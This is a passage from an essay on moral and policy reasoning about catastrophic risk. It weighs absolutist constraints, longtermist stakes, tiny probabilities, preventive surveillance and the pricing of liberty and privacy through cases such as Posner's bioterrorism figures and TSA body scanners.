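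One reply is to apply the limit to the total risk from everything an agent does. Huemer objects that a large country holds so many trials that even extremely careful courts would exceed the limit. If each juror had a personal limit instead, a verdict could depend on the jurors' past cases. Jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure the next time, while new jurors would need to be only 95 per cent sure.

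Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that the paradox disappears if the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the risk that he is innocent, and the presence of a second skier doesn't increase that risk. This fits the idea that constraints protect separate persons. But Huemer shows that such a rule can go badly wrong when many people share a risk. Suppose the limit on each person's risk is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, so the rule forbids the shooting but lets good enough consequences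 justify destroying the city.

### Can absolutists set a better limit?

Any limit also seems arbitrary, and Tarsney tries to derive one from a principle of rational choice. An option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Even people who reject expected value have good reason to avoid dominated options.

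Suppose a woman has a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint a house. The game is worth 20 to her and painting is worth 5. An absolutist ranks keeping a promise above any such value and breaking one below. If the chance that she promised is 50 per cent, both options give her a 50 per cent chance of at least 20, but painting does better at some other levels and worse at none, so it dominates. If the chance is 49 per cent, painting no longer dominates, because the game gives her a 51 per cent chance of at least 20 and painting gives her only 49. In this simple case, painting therefore dominates only if the chance that she promised is at least one half.

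This removes some of the arbitrariness, but a threshold of one half is far too lax for serious wrongs. A judge should not jail a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that absolutists may need stricter rules and treats this one as a minimum. He answers the skier paradox by judging each choice separately, so that one bullet fired at two skiers carries out two choices. He admits that this is awkward when the sniper can only shoot both or neither. There is then just one choice, and the sniper may not shoot, even though a sniper with two bullets would be allowed to kill the same two people.

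Tarsney also describes a series of cases that challenges any absolutist who accepts some risk. Suppose someone may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. If she does this 1,000 times, with different people each time, she will almost certainly kill somebody innocent. In the next case, she takes all the risks at once by pressing one button. Then the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and in the last case she also knows their names. If none of these changes matters, she may kill ten named people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step for the absolutist to reject is the one where a thousand choices become one. That won't help a government much, because a law is usually a single choice that covers many people. A detention law that jails 1,000 suspects, each 96 per cent likely to be guilty, will jail about 40 innocent people.

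Other philosophers have tried to fit absolute priorities into standard decision theory. If killing an innocent person counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, points out that a doctor would then have no reason to prefer a drug with a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient to one with a 20 per cent chance. He builds on a proposal, which he credits to Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), that people may ignore sufficiently small risks. Smith would judge whether a risk is small enough to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how probable it is.

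Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) instead keep ordinary expected value. In one version, each additional minor harm counts for less than the one before. One headache might count as 1, two as 1½ and three as 1¾, so that no number of headaches reaches 2, the badness of a death. Smith objects that this gives different weight to different people's pain. The objection is more serious for someone who thinks one person should not be tortured to prevent any number of deaths, because each additional death would have to count for less, until a billion more barely mattered.

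Huemer prefers to give up absolutism. If a wrong has a finite weight, a risk of committing it counts as that weight multiplied by the probability. If killing an innocent person counts as much as 200 deaths, a 4 per cent risk of doing so counts as 8. The sniper may then shoot one skier to save ten people, and may shoot both to save twenty, since the combined risk counts as 16. If the weight is 1,000, the risks count as 40 and 80, and the sniper may shoot neither. In both cases, shooting the two skiers is permitted only if shooting each one is, however many bullets the sniper uses. But anyone who discounts the wrong by its probability will find it hard not to treat the catastrophe the same way, and the 8,000 expected deaths then count in full.

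### The stakes-sensitivity principle

High stakes might change what people ought to do even if consequentialism is false. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a principle of this kind in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, because so many people may live then. The smallest scenario in their table, in which humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, contains 100 trillion future lives.

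In the 2021 version, the stakes-sensitivity principle has three conditions:

- The "axiological stakes" are very high, meaning that a great deal of value depends on the choice.
- There are no serious side-constraints, which are the moral rules called constraints here.
- The agent's personal prerogatives, or permissions to favour his or her own interests, are comparatively minor.

If all three hold, one ought to choose an option close to the best available. Greaves and MacAskill apply this mainly to charitable giving, careers and public spending. They allow that torture may be forbidden however high the stakes. In a note, they say that the long-term benefits of the French Revolution could not have justified the guillotine. They write that very serious constraints may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good.

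The principle therefore supports spending on vaccines much more clearly than it supports killing or torture. It would support Bostrom's freedom tag only if constant surveillance broke no serious constraint, and people who call privacy sacrosanct believe it does break one.

Mogensen and Heikkinen both respond to a 2019 version that lacks the condition about constraints. In that version, high stakes tended to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant in comparison. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen objects with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think Jones should be rescued however many viewers are watching.

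Mogensen grants that with enough viewers, leaving Jones there would produce the better outcome. Compare his pain with slightly milder pain for many more people, then with still milder pain for even more people, and so on down to mere annoyance. If each step makes the outcome worse, then annoyance for enough people is worse than Jones's pain. Mogensen concludes that we aren't always obliged to bring about the best outcome, even when an enormous amount of value is at stake. The condition added in 2021 doesn't resolve this, because leaving Jones where he is wouldn't violate any constraint against harming him.

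Greaves and MacAskill reply that small benefits to each of many people can create duties. In one of their examples, a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War can make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet may have a duty to fight. They concede in a note that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, extends the objection to risk. On the views he discusses, the strongest individual claim should be met first, and a tiny chance of a large benefit gives a person only a weak claim. In the case at the start of this section, everybody alive faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, which Greaves and MacAskill compare to the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500. Hardly anyone would ask the state to kill a stranger to spare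 them the risk of such a drive. The person the officials propose to kill has a much stronger complaint than any one of the eight billion people at risk.

Taken alone, this reasoning would also justify a government in protecting one known person no matter how many statistical deaths resulted. Heikkinen acknowledges the problem and follows Johann Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one part of what makes an act right, so the number of deaths matters too. Individual claims explain why a constraint should weigh more against a scattered risk than the total expected deaths alone would suggest, but they don't show that the constraint should prevail however large that total is.

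The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends the 2021 principle as extremely modest, since even an absolutist can accept it. He answers Charlotte Unruh, who holds that the duty to help others is limited and leaves people free to choose whom to help. Suppose a person could save a drowning stranger by pressing a button, without giving anything up. Chappell thinks it would be indecent to refuse on the grounds that the rescue wouldn't advance a favourite cause, such as music. He adds that good people want to know what they have most reason to do, not only what duty requires. This argument is persuasive about donations, but it doesn't show that a government may impose burdens on people who haven't agreed to them.

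### Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers

Once future people count, expected value can make almost any chance of catastrophe look decisive. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion saves 1,000 lives in expectation. Under a threshold of 1,000 expected deaths, that would be enough to justify killing somebody. An official could use the same reasoning to defend burning a library, jailing a critic or closing a border, because each might conceivably lower the risk by that much. But these acts might also raise the risk, since the jailed critic, for example, might have been the one to notice a fatal mistake in the government's plans.

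Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires people to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation but almost certainly saves nobody. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their own argument could fail.

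The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but this has strange results as well. Greaves and MacAskill cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a sequence of gambles. In an illustrative version, the first option is certain to save 1,000 people, and each step reduces the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value while multiplying the number saved by ten. Every step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a trillion. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must reject some step or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement. Rejecting a step would mean that a tiny loss of probability there matters more than any increase in the number of lives saved.

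Ignoring small risks is also dangerous when they accumulate. If 10,000 projects each carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a regulator that ignored risks of that size would allow about a 1 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

Greaves and MacAskill add that the chances may not be so tiny for a whole society. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending might have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks than that. The comparison works well for precautions that involve expense or inconvenience. But it doesn't show that a similar risk could justify harming a bystander, because wearing a seat belt wrongs nobody.

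Estimates of small chances also differ in how much evidence supports them. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by measuring its orbit. A one-in-a-million estimate for an unknown technology may only mean that nobody could defend a better number. Multiplying that estimate by the world's eight billion people gives an expected death toll that is little more than a guess, even though it looks as exact as one calculated for an asteroid.

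### Choosing by the worst case

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign them probabilities. Officials may then choose the option whose worst case is least bad, a rule that economists and philosophers call maximin. Sunstein rejects the broader precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against any serious risk without waiting for proof. Since regulation creates risks too, that principle would forbid both acting and doing nothing. He develops the anti-catastrophe principle in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), and he wants officials to consider the costs and dangers of the precautions themselves.

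Maximin avoids invented probabilities, and it works well for the ban on mirror bacteria. The worst result of the ban is a lost scientific achievement, while the worst result of making the bacteria could be mass death. Maximin is less helpful with universal surveillance. Without surveillance, somebody might destroy civilization. With it, a tyranny might take control of the system and never lose power, or might start a war that destroys civilization. If the worst cases are about equally bad, maximin gives no reason to prefer either policy, and officials still have to judge which worst case is more likely.

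### Should protection exist before the danger does?

Bostrom argues that a government that waits for good evidence of a particular danger may act too late, even though waiting would avoid many of these difficulties. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill on a vast scale. The state would then have days or even hours to respond, but building a reliable surveillance system and winning political support for it would take many years. International agreements can take decades. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war threatened them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

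Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that even building it would bring some of the dangers of using it. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give enormous power to anyone who later wanted to abuse them. Bostrom answers that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a state from building a worse one in a panic. He also thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

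The timing argument works only for a certain range of warning times. Suppose the system takes ten years to build and one day to switch on. Keeping it on standby helps only if a danger gives between one day and ten years' warning. With more warning, the state can wait and build the system then, and with less, it can't switch the system on in time. The shorter the expected warning, the stronger the case for leaving the system on permanently, which standby was supposed to avoid. Operators would also need to test the software on real people and practise responding to alarms, just as Luban's torturers would need to keep in practice.

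The risk of misuse also lasts as long as the equipment does. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a government would turn the system against its citizens, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be about 40 per cent. The chance of a dangerous discovery also accumulates, so comparing the two risks requires figures that nobody has.

Bostrom is right that some protection has to exist before a threat appears, but surveillance is only one kind. Vaccine factories, stocks of protective masks and laboratories that monitor for new diseases also take years to prepare. They cover fewer dangers than the freedom tag would, but they would also be less useful to a government that wanted to persecute its critics.

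## Can liberty, privacy or dignity be measured against lives saved?

A government choosing between vaccine factories and freedom tags can find out what each would cost. But the tags would also take away privacy, and officials need some way to compare that loss with the lives the tags might save. Economists usually convert both into money. Many philosophers think privacy, liberty and dignity are the wrong kind of thing to convert. Economists who have tried have had great trouble finding the figures.

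### Posner's case for setting a price

Richard Posner wanted exceptions to the torture ban to go unacknowledged, but he favours openness about other limits. He argues in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006) that every security policy already places a value on liberty. If a state refuses to open private letters when doing so would prevent one death a year, it has in effect decided that the privacy of letters is worth more than that life. Posner would rather officials made such decisions deliberately, so that others could check them. In the 2006 book, he says a right has the correct scope when widening it slightly would lose more in safety than it gained in liberty, and narrowing it slightly would lose more in liberty than it gained in safety.

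The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, make the same case with a graph. On their graph, expected losses from terrorism rise at an increasing rate as civil liberties expand. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people came to believe that the curve was higher and steeper than they had thought. The best point on the new curve has both less liberty and more terrorism than the best point on the old one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser conclude that nobody can keep either liberty or safety at its maximum, so their argument counts against demands for zero risk as much as against absolute rights. But the graph applies only if some gain in safety would make up for any loss of liberty, which an absolutist denies.

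Posner uses "catastrophe" to mean an event that threatens all or a very large part of the world's population, according to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), a summary of a talk he gave in Washington. He said such dangers carry an "imagination cost" because most people find them too weird to take seriously. Putting figures on them is one way to get people's attention.

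Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies a loss by its probability to find out how much prevention is worth. Nobody knows the probability of a devastating bioterrorist attack, so Posner works backwards from what the government already spends. The legal scholar Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the 2004 book, and the magazine article Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* both set out the calculation:

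1. An engineered plague kills 100 million Americans.
2. At $7 million per life, the deaths cost $700 trillion.
3. Suffering and other harms add $300 trillion, for a total of $1 quadrillion, or a thousand trillion.
4. The United States spends about $2 billion a year on preventing such an attack. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000.

On this reasoning, spending $2 billion a year is about right if the annual chance of the attack is 1 in 500,000. Posner thinks the chance is much higher, so he concludes that the country should do more. Parson agrees and guesses that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, fifty times the spending.

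Economists infer figures like the $7 million from decisions about small risks. If workers want an extra $700 a year to take a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $7 million for one expected death. This does not mean that anybody would agree to die for $7 million.

Reason objects that Posner counts too little of the present spending, because intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect people against a plague. It guesses that the true total implies a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That guess seems high, since a probability of 1 in 1,000 would require spending of $1 trillion a year, roughly twice the American defence budget at the time. Still, the implied probability depends on what one counts as prevention.

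Parson points out that the calculation has a deeper problem because it ignores whether more spending would work. If E is annual spending, P the remaining probability of catastrophe, and L the loss, the total cost is E + P × L. If each additional 1 per cent of spending lowers P by *a* per cent, that cost is lowest when E = *a* × P × L. Posner's division is correct only if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.1, the government should spend a tenth of the expected loss, and if spending has no effect, it should spend nothing. Posner could answer that he wants only a rough comparison. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, $2 billion would be enough only if *a* were 0.02 or less.

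Posner's calculation also has no figure for liberty. Parson notes that preventing bioterrorism depends mainly on wider police powers, controls on research and limits on civil liberties, and only a little on money. When Posner reaches these measures, he drops his method without comment and relies on his sense that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm. He also leaves out the liberties people have already lost when he counts what prevention now costs. So his figures may show that the danger deserves more effort, but they cannot show whether that effort should go into vaccines or searches.

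The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling had a mixed view of Posner's book, according to the summary of her review in Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005). She praised its explanation of why unknowable probabilities and incalculable benefits make conventional cost-benefit analysis so unreliable for catastrophes, but was disappointed that the book still uses the method.

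### Values without a common scale

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options have no common measure. If so, better data would not make them comparable. He calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His test is whether one could improve slightly without becoming better than the other.

A hypothetical city could prevent 20 deaths a year by putting cameras on every street. A citizen compares the city with and without cameras and judges neither better. If the cameras would prevent 21 deaths instead, the city with cameras would be better than before, but the citizen might still not judge it better than the city without them. If the two had been equal at 20 deaths, the extra life saved would have made the cameras the better choice. So they were not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent the citizen's judgment.

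A defender of measurement can say that the citizen is merely unsure, and that the two cities might have exact values the citizen cannot detect, just as two piles of sand have exact weights that nobody can judge by eye. Raz's test does not rule this out, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in these hidden values, since sand can be weighed on a scale and nobody has suggested an equivalent for privacy.

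The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that some values have no common unit but denies that this prevents comparison. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo and with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad artist. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, although music and visual art share no unit of creativity. Chang then imagines Talentlessi improving in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Neither is better and they are not exactly equal, so she says that they are "on a par".

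The same reasoning applies to privacy and safety. We can tell without a common unit that X-raying bags is worth it if it saves thousands of lives, and that putting a camera in every bedroom is not worth it if it prevents one sprained ankle. Raz's objection therefore defeats the claim of an exact exchange rate, but it gives no reason to refuse every comparison. It also matters least when the stakes are furthest apart, as they may well be in a real catastrophe.

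In the range between, the options are on a par, and saving a few more lives does not settle the choice. Chang thinks a person can rationally resolve such a choice by committing to one option, such as life as a musician rather than a lawyer. This solution is much harder to accept when a government uses it, because its commitment also binds citizens who would have committed to the other option.

### Objections to the price itself

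Putting a price on a value may also betray it. Kant wrote that a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal worth, whereas a thing with dignity has no equivalent. In Raz's example, a person offered money to leave a spouse is indignant for a similar reason.

This objection is strong against an actual offer but weaker against a figure that officials use only to compare policies. A government that values lives at $7 million when it plans roads is not offering to buy anybody's life, and the figure can even protect people by obliging the government to spend money on crash barriers. But a person who thinks torture violates dignity objects to the act, and calling the price an accounting device does not answer that objection. A figure for the harm of torture still implies that some amount of money, and so some number of crash barriers, would make up for it.

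Ronald Dworkin gave a reason to leave rights out of calculations of overall benefit altogether. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he described rights as trumps. If people have a right to speak, the government may not silence them merely because the community as a whole would be better off. A right that gave way whenever the calculation went against it would add nothing to the calculation. So it is a mistake to treat the loss of free speech as a large harm to be weighed against the benefits, because the right exists to stop officials from deciding that way.

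Dworkin did not think that rights were absolute. He allowed a government to override one to protect a competing right, to prevent a catastrophe, or perhaps to obtain a clear and major public benefit. Small gains spread over many people, such as shorter queues, therefore do not justify overriding a right on his view, but officials still have to decide when a catastrophe is likely enough to count. To do so, they need probabilities and some estimate of the harm, but they do not need to put a value on the right itself.

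A total also hides the fact that the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose a detention law gives 300 million people a sense of safety that each values at $2 a year, or $600 million altogether. It also jails 1,000 innocent people, and an economist values each one's loss at $500,000, or $500 million in total. The gains exceed the losses by $100 million. Economists would call the law efficient because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them anything.

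Sunstein (2005) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that cost-benefit analysis is easiest to defend when the people who benefit from a rule also pay nearly all of its cost, as when a safety standard raises the price of their drinking water, and harder to defend when they pay little. Searching every air passenger is close to the easy case. Detention without trial is a hard one, and Dworkin wrote in 2003 that the real balance there was between the majority's security and other people's rights. Jeremy Waldron has criticized the image of balancing on similar grounds.

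### Looking for a price

In February 2003 the White House Office of Management and Budget asked the public how agencies might measure the burdens of new security rules, including their effects on time, convenience, privacy and economic productivity (OMB 2003). John Graham, the office's regulatory chief, hoped that merely identifying these burdens would lead agencies to look for less intrusive alternatives.

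In *brief notes to OMB on cost benefit* (Love, 2003), James Love, who ran a consumer group, listed the monthly fee for keeping a telephone number out of the directory, which was $1.71 in Virginia, $1.45 in Maryland and 81 cents in Washington, DC. He also noted that the clothing chain Gap had offered customers 15 per cent off for an email address. He then divided the cost of American military operations by the number of people they were meant to free or protect, which gave about $4,100 for each Iraqi, $6,710 for each Bosnian Muslim and $33 for each Somali.

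None of these figures measures what a security rule takes away. Regulators set the telephone fees, so a Virginian who paid twice as much as a Washingtonian did not necessarily value privacy twice as much. Shoppers can refuse to give Gap an email address, and Gap, unlike a government, cannot arrest them. The military figures would make a Bosnian's freedom worth two hundred times a Somali's, so they more plausibly reflect American budgets and strategy.

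Love attached a New York Times story about the request, which said it also covered lost liberty. The idea had unexpected supporters, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He had often attacked cost-benefit analysis as a way to block environmental rules, but he now wanted officials to count lost freedom because they would otherwise treat its value as zero. Lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union agreed. A defence analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, feared that the exercise would bog down security decisions in bureaucratic debate.

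Later that year OMB (2003) published its response. It reported 22 comments on security rules, most of them in favour of cost-benefit methods, and it added civil rights and liberties to the costs that agencies should consider. It noted that courts allow metal detectors in airports, but that even a lawful search diminishes privacy, so an agency should ask whether the benefits justify that loss. Where an agency cannot value the loss in money, it should at least try to say how many people the rule would affect.

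OMB offered no method for putting a price on liberty, privacy or dignity. Its report lists 69 security rules. Of the 58 numbered 12 to 69, only two have a dollar figure for benefits and about a dozen have one for costs. The rules that most affected liberty generally have no dollar figures. A rule on registering and monitoring certain foreign visitors has none, for example, while a rule on warning transponders for ships lists $79 million in costs and $31 million in benefits.

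With no market data to use, Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed about 95 Harvard law students about airport screening in spring 2002. Airlines could search everyone, which would delay all passengers, or search only people who fitted a profile based on characteristics such as race, age and national origin. One group read that screeners would not single them out, and the other read that screeners would. The table gives the percentage who favoured profiling.

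| Delay for everyone if there is no profiling | Students whom screeners would not single out | Students whom screeners would single out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 44.7 | 50.0 |
| 30 minutes | 55.3 | 52.1 |
| 60 minutes | 73.9 | 56.3 |

In the first group, about three students in ten rejected profiling to save everyone ten minutes but accepted it to save everyone an hour. They, at least, were willing to trade equal treatment for time. The length of the delay made little difference to students who expected to be searched themselves. In the second group, 62.5 per cent of the white students accepted profiling to avoid a ten-minute delay, but only 25 per cent of the nonwhite students did, though there were just 16 of them, so the exact figure means little. A single trade-off rate based on the average response would mostly reflect the views of people with less to fear from profiling.

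The students were also trading equality for time, since the questions asked them to weigh profiling against a longer wait and never against a number of deaths. Viscusi and Zeckhauser expected students who thought terrorism more dangerous to be more willing to accept targeted searches, but they found no such effect. This makes it harder to treat the students' answers as a measure of how much equality they would give up for safety. On a separate question, which also didn't specify how much safety would be gained, 36.2 per cent of the students supported making it easier for the authorities to read mail and email or tap phones without a person's knowledge to prevent terrorism.

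A later study, described in Newswise's *Study reveals what air travelers will tolerate for non-discriminatory security screening* (2017), came closer to putting a value on equal treatment. It estimated an "equity premium", the amount of money, waiting time, convenience and safety that travellers would give up to have screeners treat everyone equally. The study was better designed, but it still measured what equal treatment is worth to travellers in general, when the people with the complaint are those whom screeners would otherwise pick out.

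The value people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein reported an experiment in 2013 in which they randomly gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous or a $12 card that did not, and let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the other card gave up $2 to become anonymous. A government that asked citizens what they would pay for privacy would probably get a much lower figure than one that asked what they would accept for losing it. Economics does not settle which question is the right one, because that depends on whether people already have a right to the privacy.

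### How much depends on the probability?

Even if the value of liberty could be measured perfectly, the number of lives saved by limiting it would remain uncertain. Posner's analysis of a physics experiment shows how much the result can depend on one guess. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened a powerful particle collider. A few people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert all the matter around it and crush the Earth into a sphere about 100 metres across. Most physicists thought this almost impossible, and it has not happened.

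In Parson's reconstruction of Posner's figures, the collider would bring a net benefit of about $400 million before counting the risk that it destroys the Earth. Posner puts the cost of losing the Earth at $600 trillion and the annual chance of the collider causing that at 1 in 10 million. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting, which turns the net benefit into a net loss of $100 million. But CERN, the European physics laboratory, had estimated that the annual chance was at most 1 in 500 million. At that chance, the expected loss over ten years falls to about $10 million, and the collider is worthwhile again.

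The $600 trillion figure depends on an unusually low value of life. For dangers with an annual probability below one in a million, Posner divides the value of a life by about a hundred, to $50,000. Parson finds none of his reasons for this persuasive. The cut leads to an odd result in Posner's discussion of asteroids, where an impact that kills 1.5 billion people costs $3 quadrillion, five times as much as one that kills everybody. With a conventional value of life, the collider's $10 million risk would rise to between $400 million and $1 billion, again enough to cancel the benefit.

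Parson thinks a decision like the one about the collider will never really depend on the figures. People disagree about whether pursuing fundamental knowledge is among the noblest human aims or a dangerous indulgence, and Posner's figure of $250 million a year for the research's benefits does not capture that disagreement. Parson would use cost-benefit analysis for asteroids, where the main question is how much to spend on telescopes, and largely for climate change. He would not rely on it for the collider or bioterrorism, because those choices also determine what kind of society people will live in.

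Survey answers about terrorism are no more reliable than Posner's guesses. Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked some students how many people would die in the next year from foreign terrorists' attacks on planes, and others how many would die from all terrorist attacks by foreigners. The median best guesses were about 76 and 100, which was not a statistically significant difference, though the second question covers far more. In a follow-up, *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2005), more than half of the respondents said their estimate of the risk had not risen after September 2001, although government spending and insurance markets suggested that estimates had risen a great deal.

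### How many attacks must a scanner prevent?

Break-even analysis is a way to calculate how often a measure would have to prevent an attack to be worth its cost. People can then judge whether that rate is likely, without having to guess the probability at the start. If C is the annual cost and L is the loss from one attack, the measure breaks even when it prevents one attack every L ÷ C years.

The US Transportation Security Administration used this method for the body scanners that look for explosives under passengers' clothes. In 2011 a federal appeals court ordered it to take public comments on the scanners, which led to the TSA rule *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). The rule puts the annual cost at $204.57 million and says the scanners must prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years to break even, depending on the size of the aircraft. Multiplying the annual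 cost by those intervals shows that the agency must have assumed losses of about $1.07 billion per attack for the smallest aircraft and $4.81 billion for the largest. These figures include only the major direct costs of an attack. If a bombing also emptied airports for months, the scanners could break even by preventing attacks less often.

TSA's summary lists costs for staff, training, equipment, electricity, the removal of older machines and $2.60 million of passengers' time, but none for privacy. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) had already objected to this omission in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, their comments on the original proposal. They argued that people wear clothes partly to control who sees their bodies, and that the scanners defeat that control for everyone who walks through them.

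Working backwards shows how much the omission matters. Suppose the scanners prevent one attack on a large aircraft every ten years, a benefit worth $481 million a year. Subtracting the $204.57 million in costs leaves about $276 million. If the machines scan 500 million passengers a year (an invented but plausible number), that is 55 cents per passenger. The scanners are worth having only if the average passenger would value the lost privacy at less than that. The calculation doesn't establish what the privacy is worth, but it gives people a question they can debate, which is missing from the agency's table.

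The method has its own weaknesses. An attack counts as prevented only if it would otherwise have succeeded, despite locked cockpit doors, alert passengers and faulty bombs. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart assumed higher costs than TSA later did, and assumed that the scanners would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. They concluded that more than one attack every two years would have to originate at American airports before the scanners paid for themselves. Terrorists may also switch targets, as several people who wrote to OMB pointed out. If a bomb kept off a plane goes off on a train instead, the calculation would include the lives saved on the plane but leave out those lost on the train.

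All the actual attempts at measurement concern dangers far smaller than the ones Posner considers. For a plague that costs $1 quadrillion, a programme costing $100 billion a year breaks even if it prevents one such plague every 10,000 years, and no experience could show whether it does. Almost any programme passes such a test, including one that takes away a great deal of liberty, so break-even analysis is most informative for ordinary terrorism and least for catastrophe.

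### Deciding without a price

Officials can often reject an option without deciding how many lives privacy is worth. Some early airport scanners showed an officer an image of the passenger's body. Later software marks suspicious spots on an outline that looks the same for everyone, and in 2012 Congress made it compulsory. If the two versions find the same objects, the outline is better for privacy and no worse for safety, so it is preferable however much privacy is worth.

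This works only for the options being considered. Harper and colleagues objected that TSA presented the software as a gain for privacy by assuming the scanners would be used. The newer scanner finds more than a metal detector but also reveals more, so neither is better for both security and privacy. Ranking them requires judging which difference matters more, though Chang's argument suggests that people can do this without a common unit of measurement.

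Rankings also don't show how much worse one outcome is than another. Nearly everybody considers a plague that kills 100 million people worse than life under constant surveillance. That doesn't imply that a 1-in-10,000 chance of the plague is worse than certain surveillance. Officials would have to rank the two policies directly, including their risks, and people who rank the outcomes the same way may rank the policies differently.

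Sometimes a limit on liberty can be weighed against a greater loss of liberty. Parson observes that a catastrophic attack would surely lead to restrictions far more severe than any that governments have proposed. A modest limit now might therefore preserve more freedom overall. Even Rawls could consider this reason, because he allows liberty to be restricted only for the sake of liberty. This approach avoids converting liberty into money or lives, but it needs evidence that the limit would make an attack less likely.

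An agency could also decide case by case and give reasons. It could publish how many people it expects to search, how many of them will be innocent, what the search involves and how many deaths it hopes to prevent, without converting these to a single measure, and then explain its choice. Courts reason similarly when they ask whether a limit is proportionate. In its explanation, the agency can address things that a price obscures, such as whether every search falls on the same minority.

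Posner would reply that the decision still puts an implicit value on privacy. If an agency refuses to search a million people to save one life but agrees to search ten million to save one life elsewhere, it has valued each person's privacy at most a tenth as much in the second case. This is a fair use of numbers. The agency may have a good reason for the difference, perhaps that the first search is a strip search and the second a glance at a bag. If it has none, the comparison reveals an inconsistency without anyone having to put a dollar value on a search.

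People also need to be able to read the reasons they are given. The TSA kept secret its analysis of how much the scanners reduced risk, and Harper and colleagues argued that it could have published the essentials without revealing anything useful to terrorists. Openness is harder for bioterrorism, because a serious debate about which measures work would have to take place partly in private. Parson thinks some wider police powers may be justified, but he is deeply sceptical about whom to trust with the decision.

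## How do people respond when asked to trade a sacred value?

An agency could publish a carefully reasoned figure for how many people it would search to save one life and still cause an uproar, because many people object to the comparison itself. To explain when people object, Tetlock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of choice. A routine choice is between two ordinary goods, such as money and a house. A taboo choice sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a child's life against a hospital's budget. A tragic choice sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

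A government that reads private letters to save money on policing makes a taboo choice. If it reads them to prevent a catastrophe that would cause mass death, the choice is tragic, because people hold both privacy and life sacred. Most of the limits that Joy, Bostrom and Mittiga discuss would therefore count as tragic, unless citizens suspect that the government's real motive is money or convenience.

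### Outrage at buying and selling

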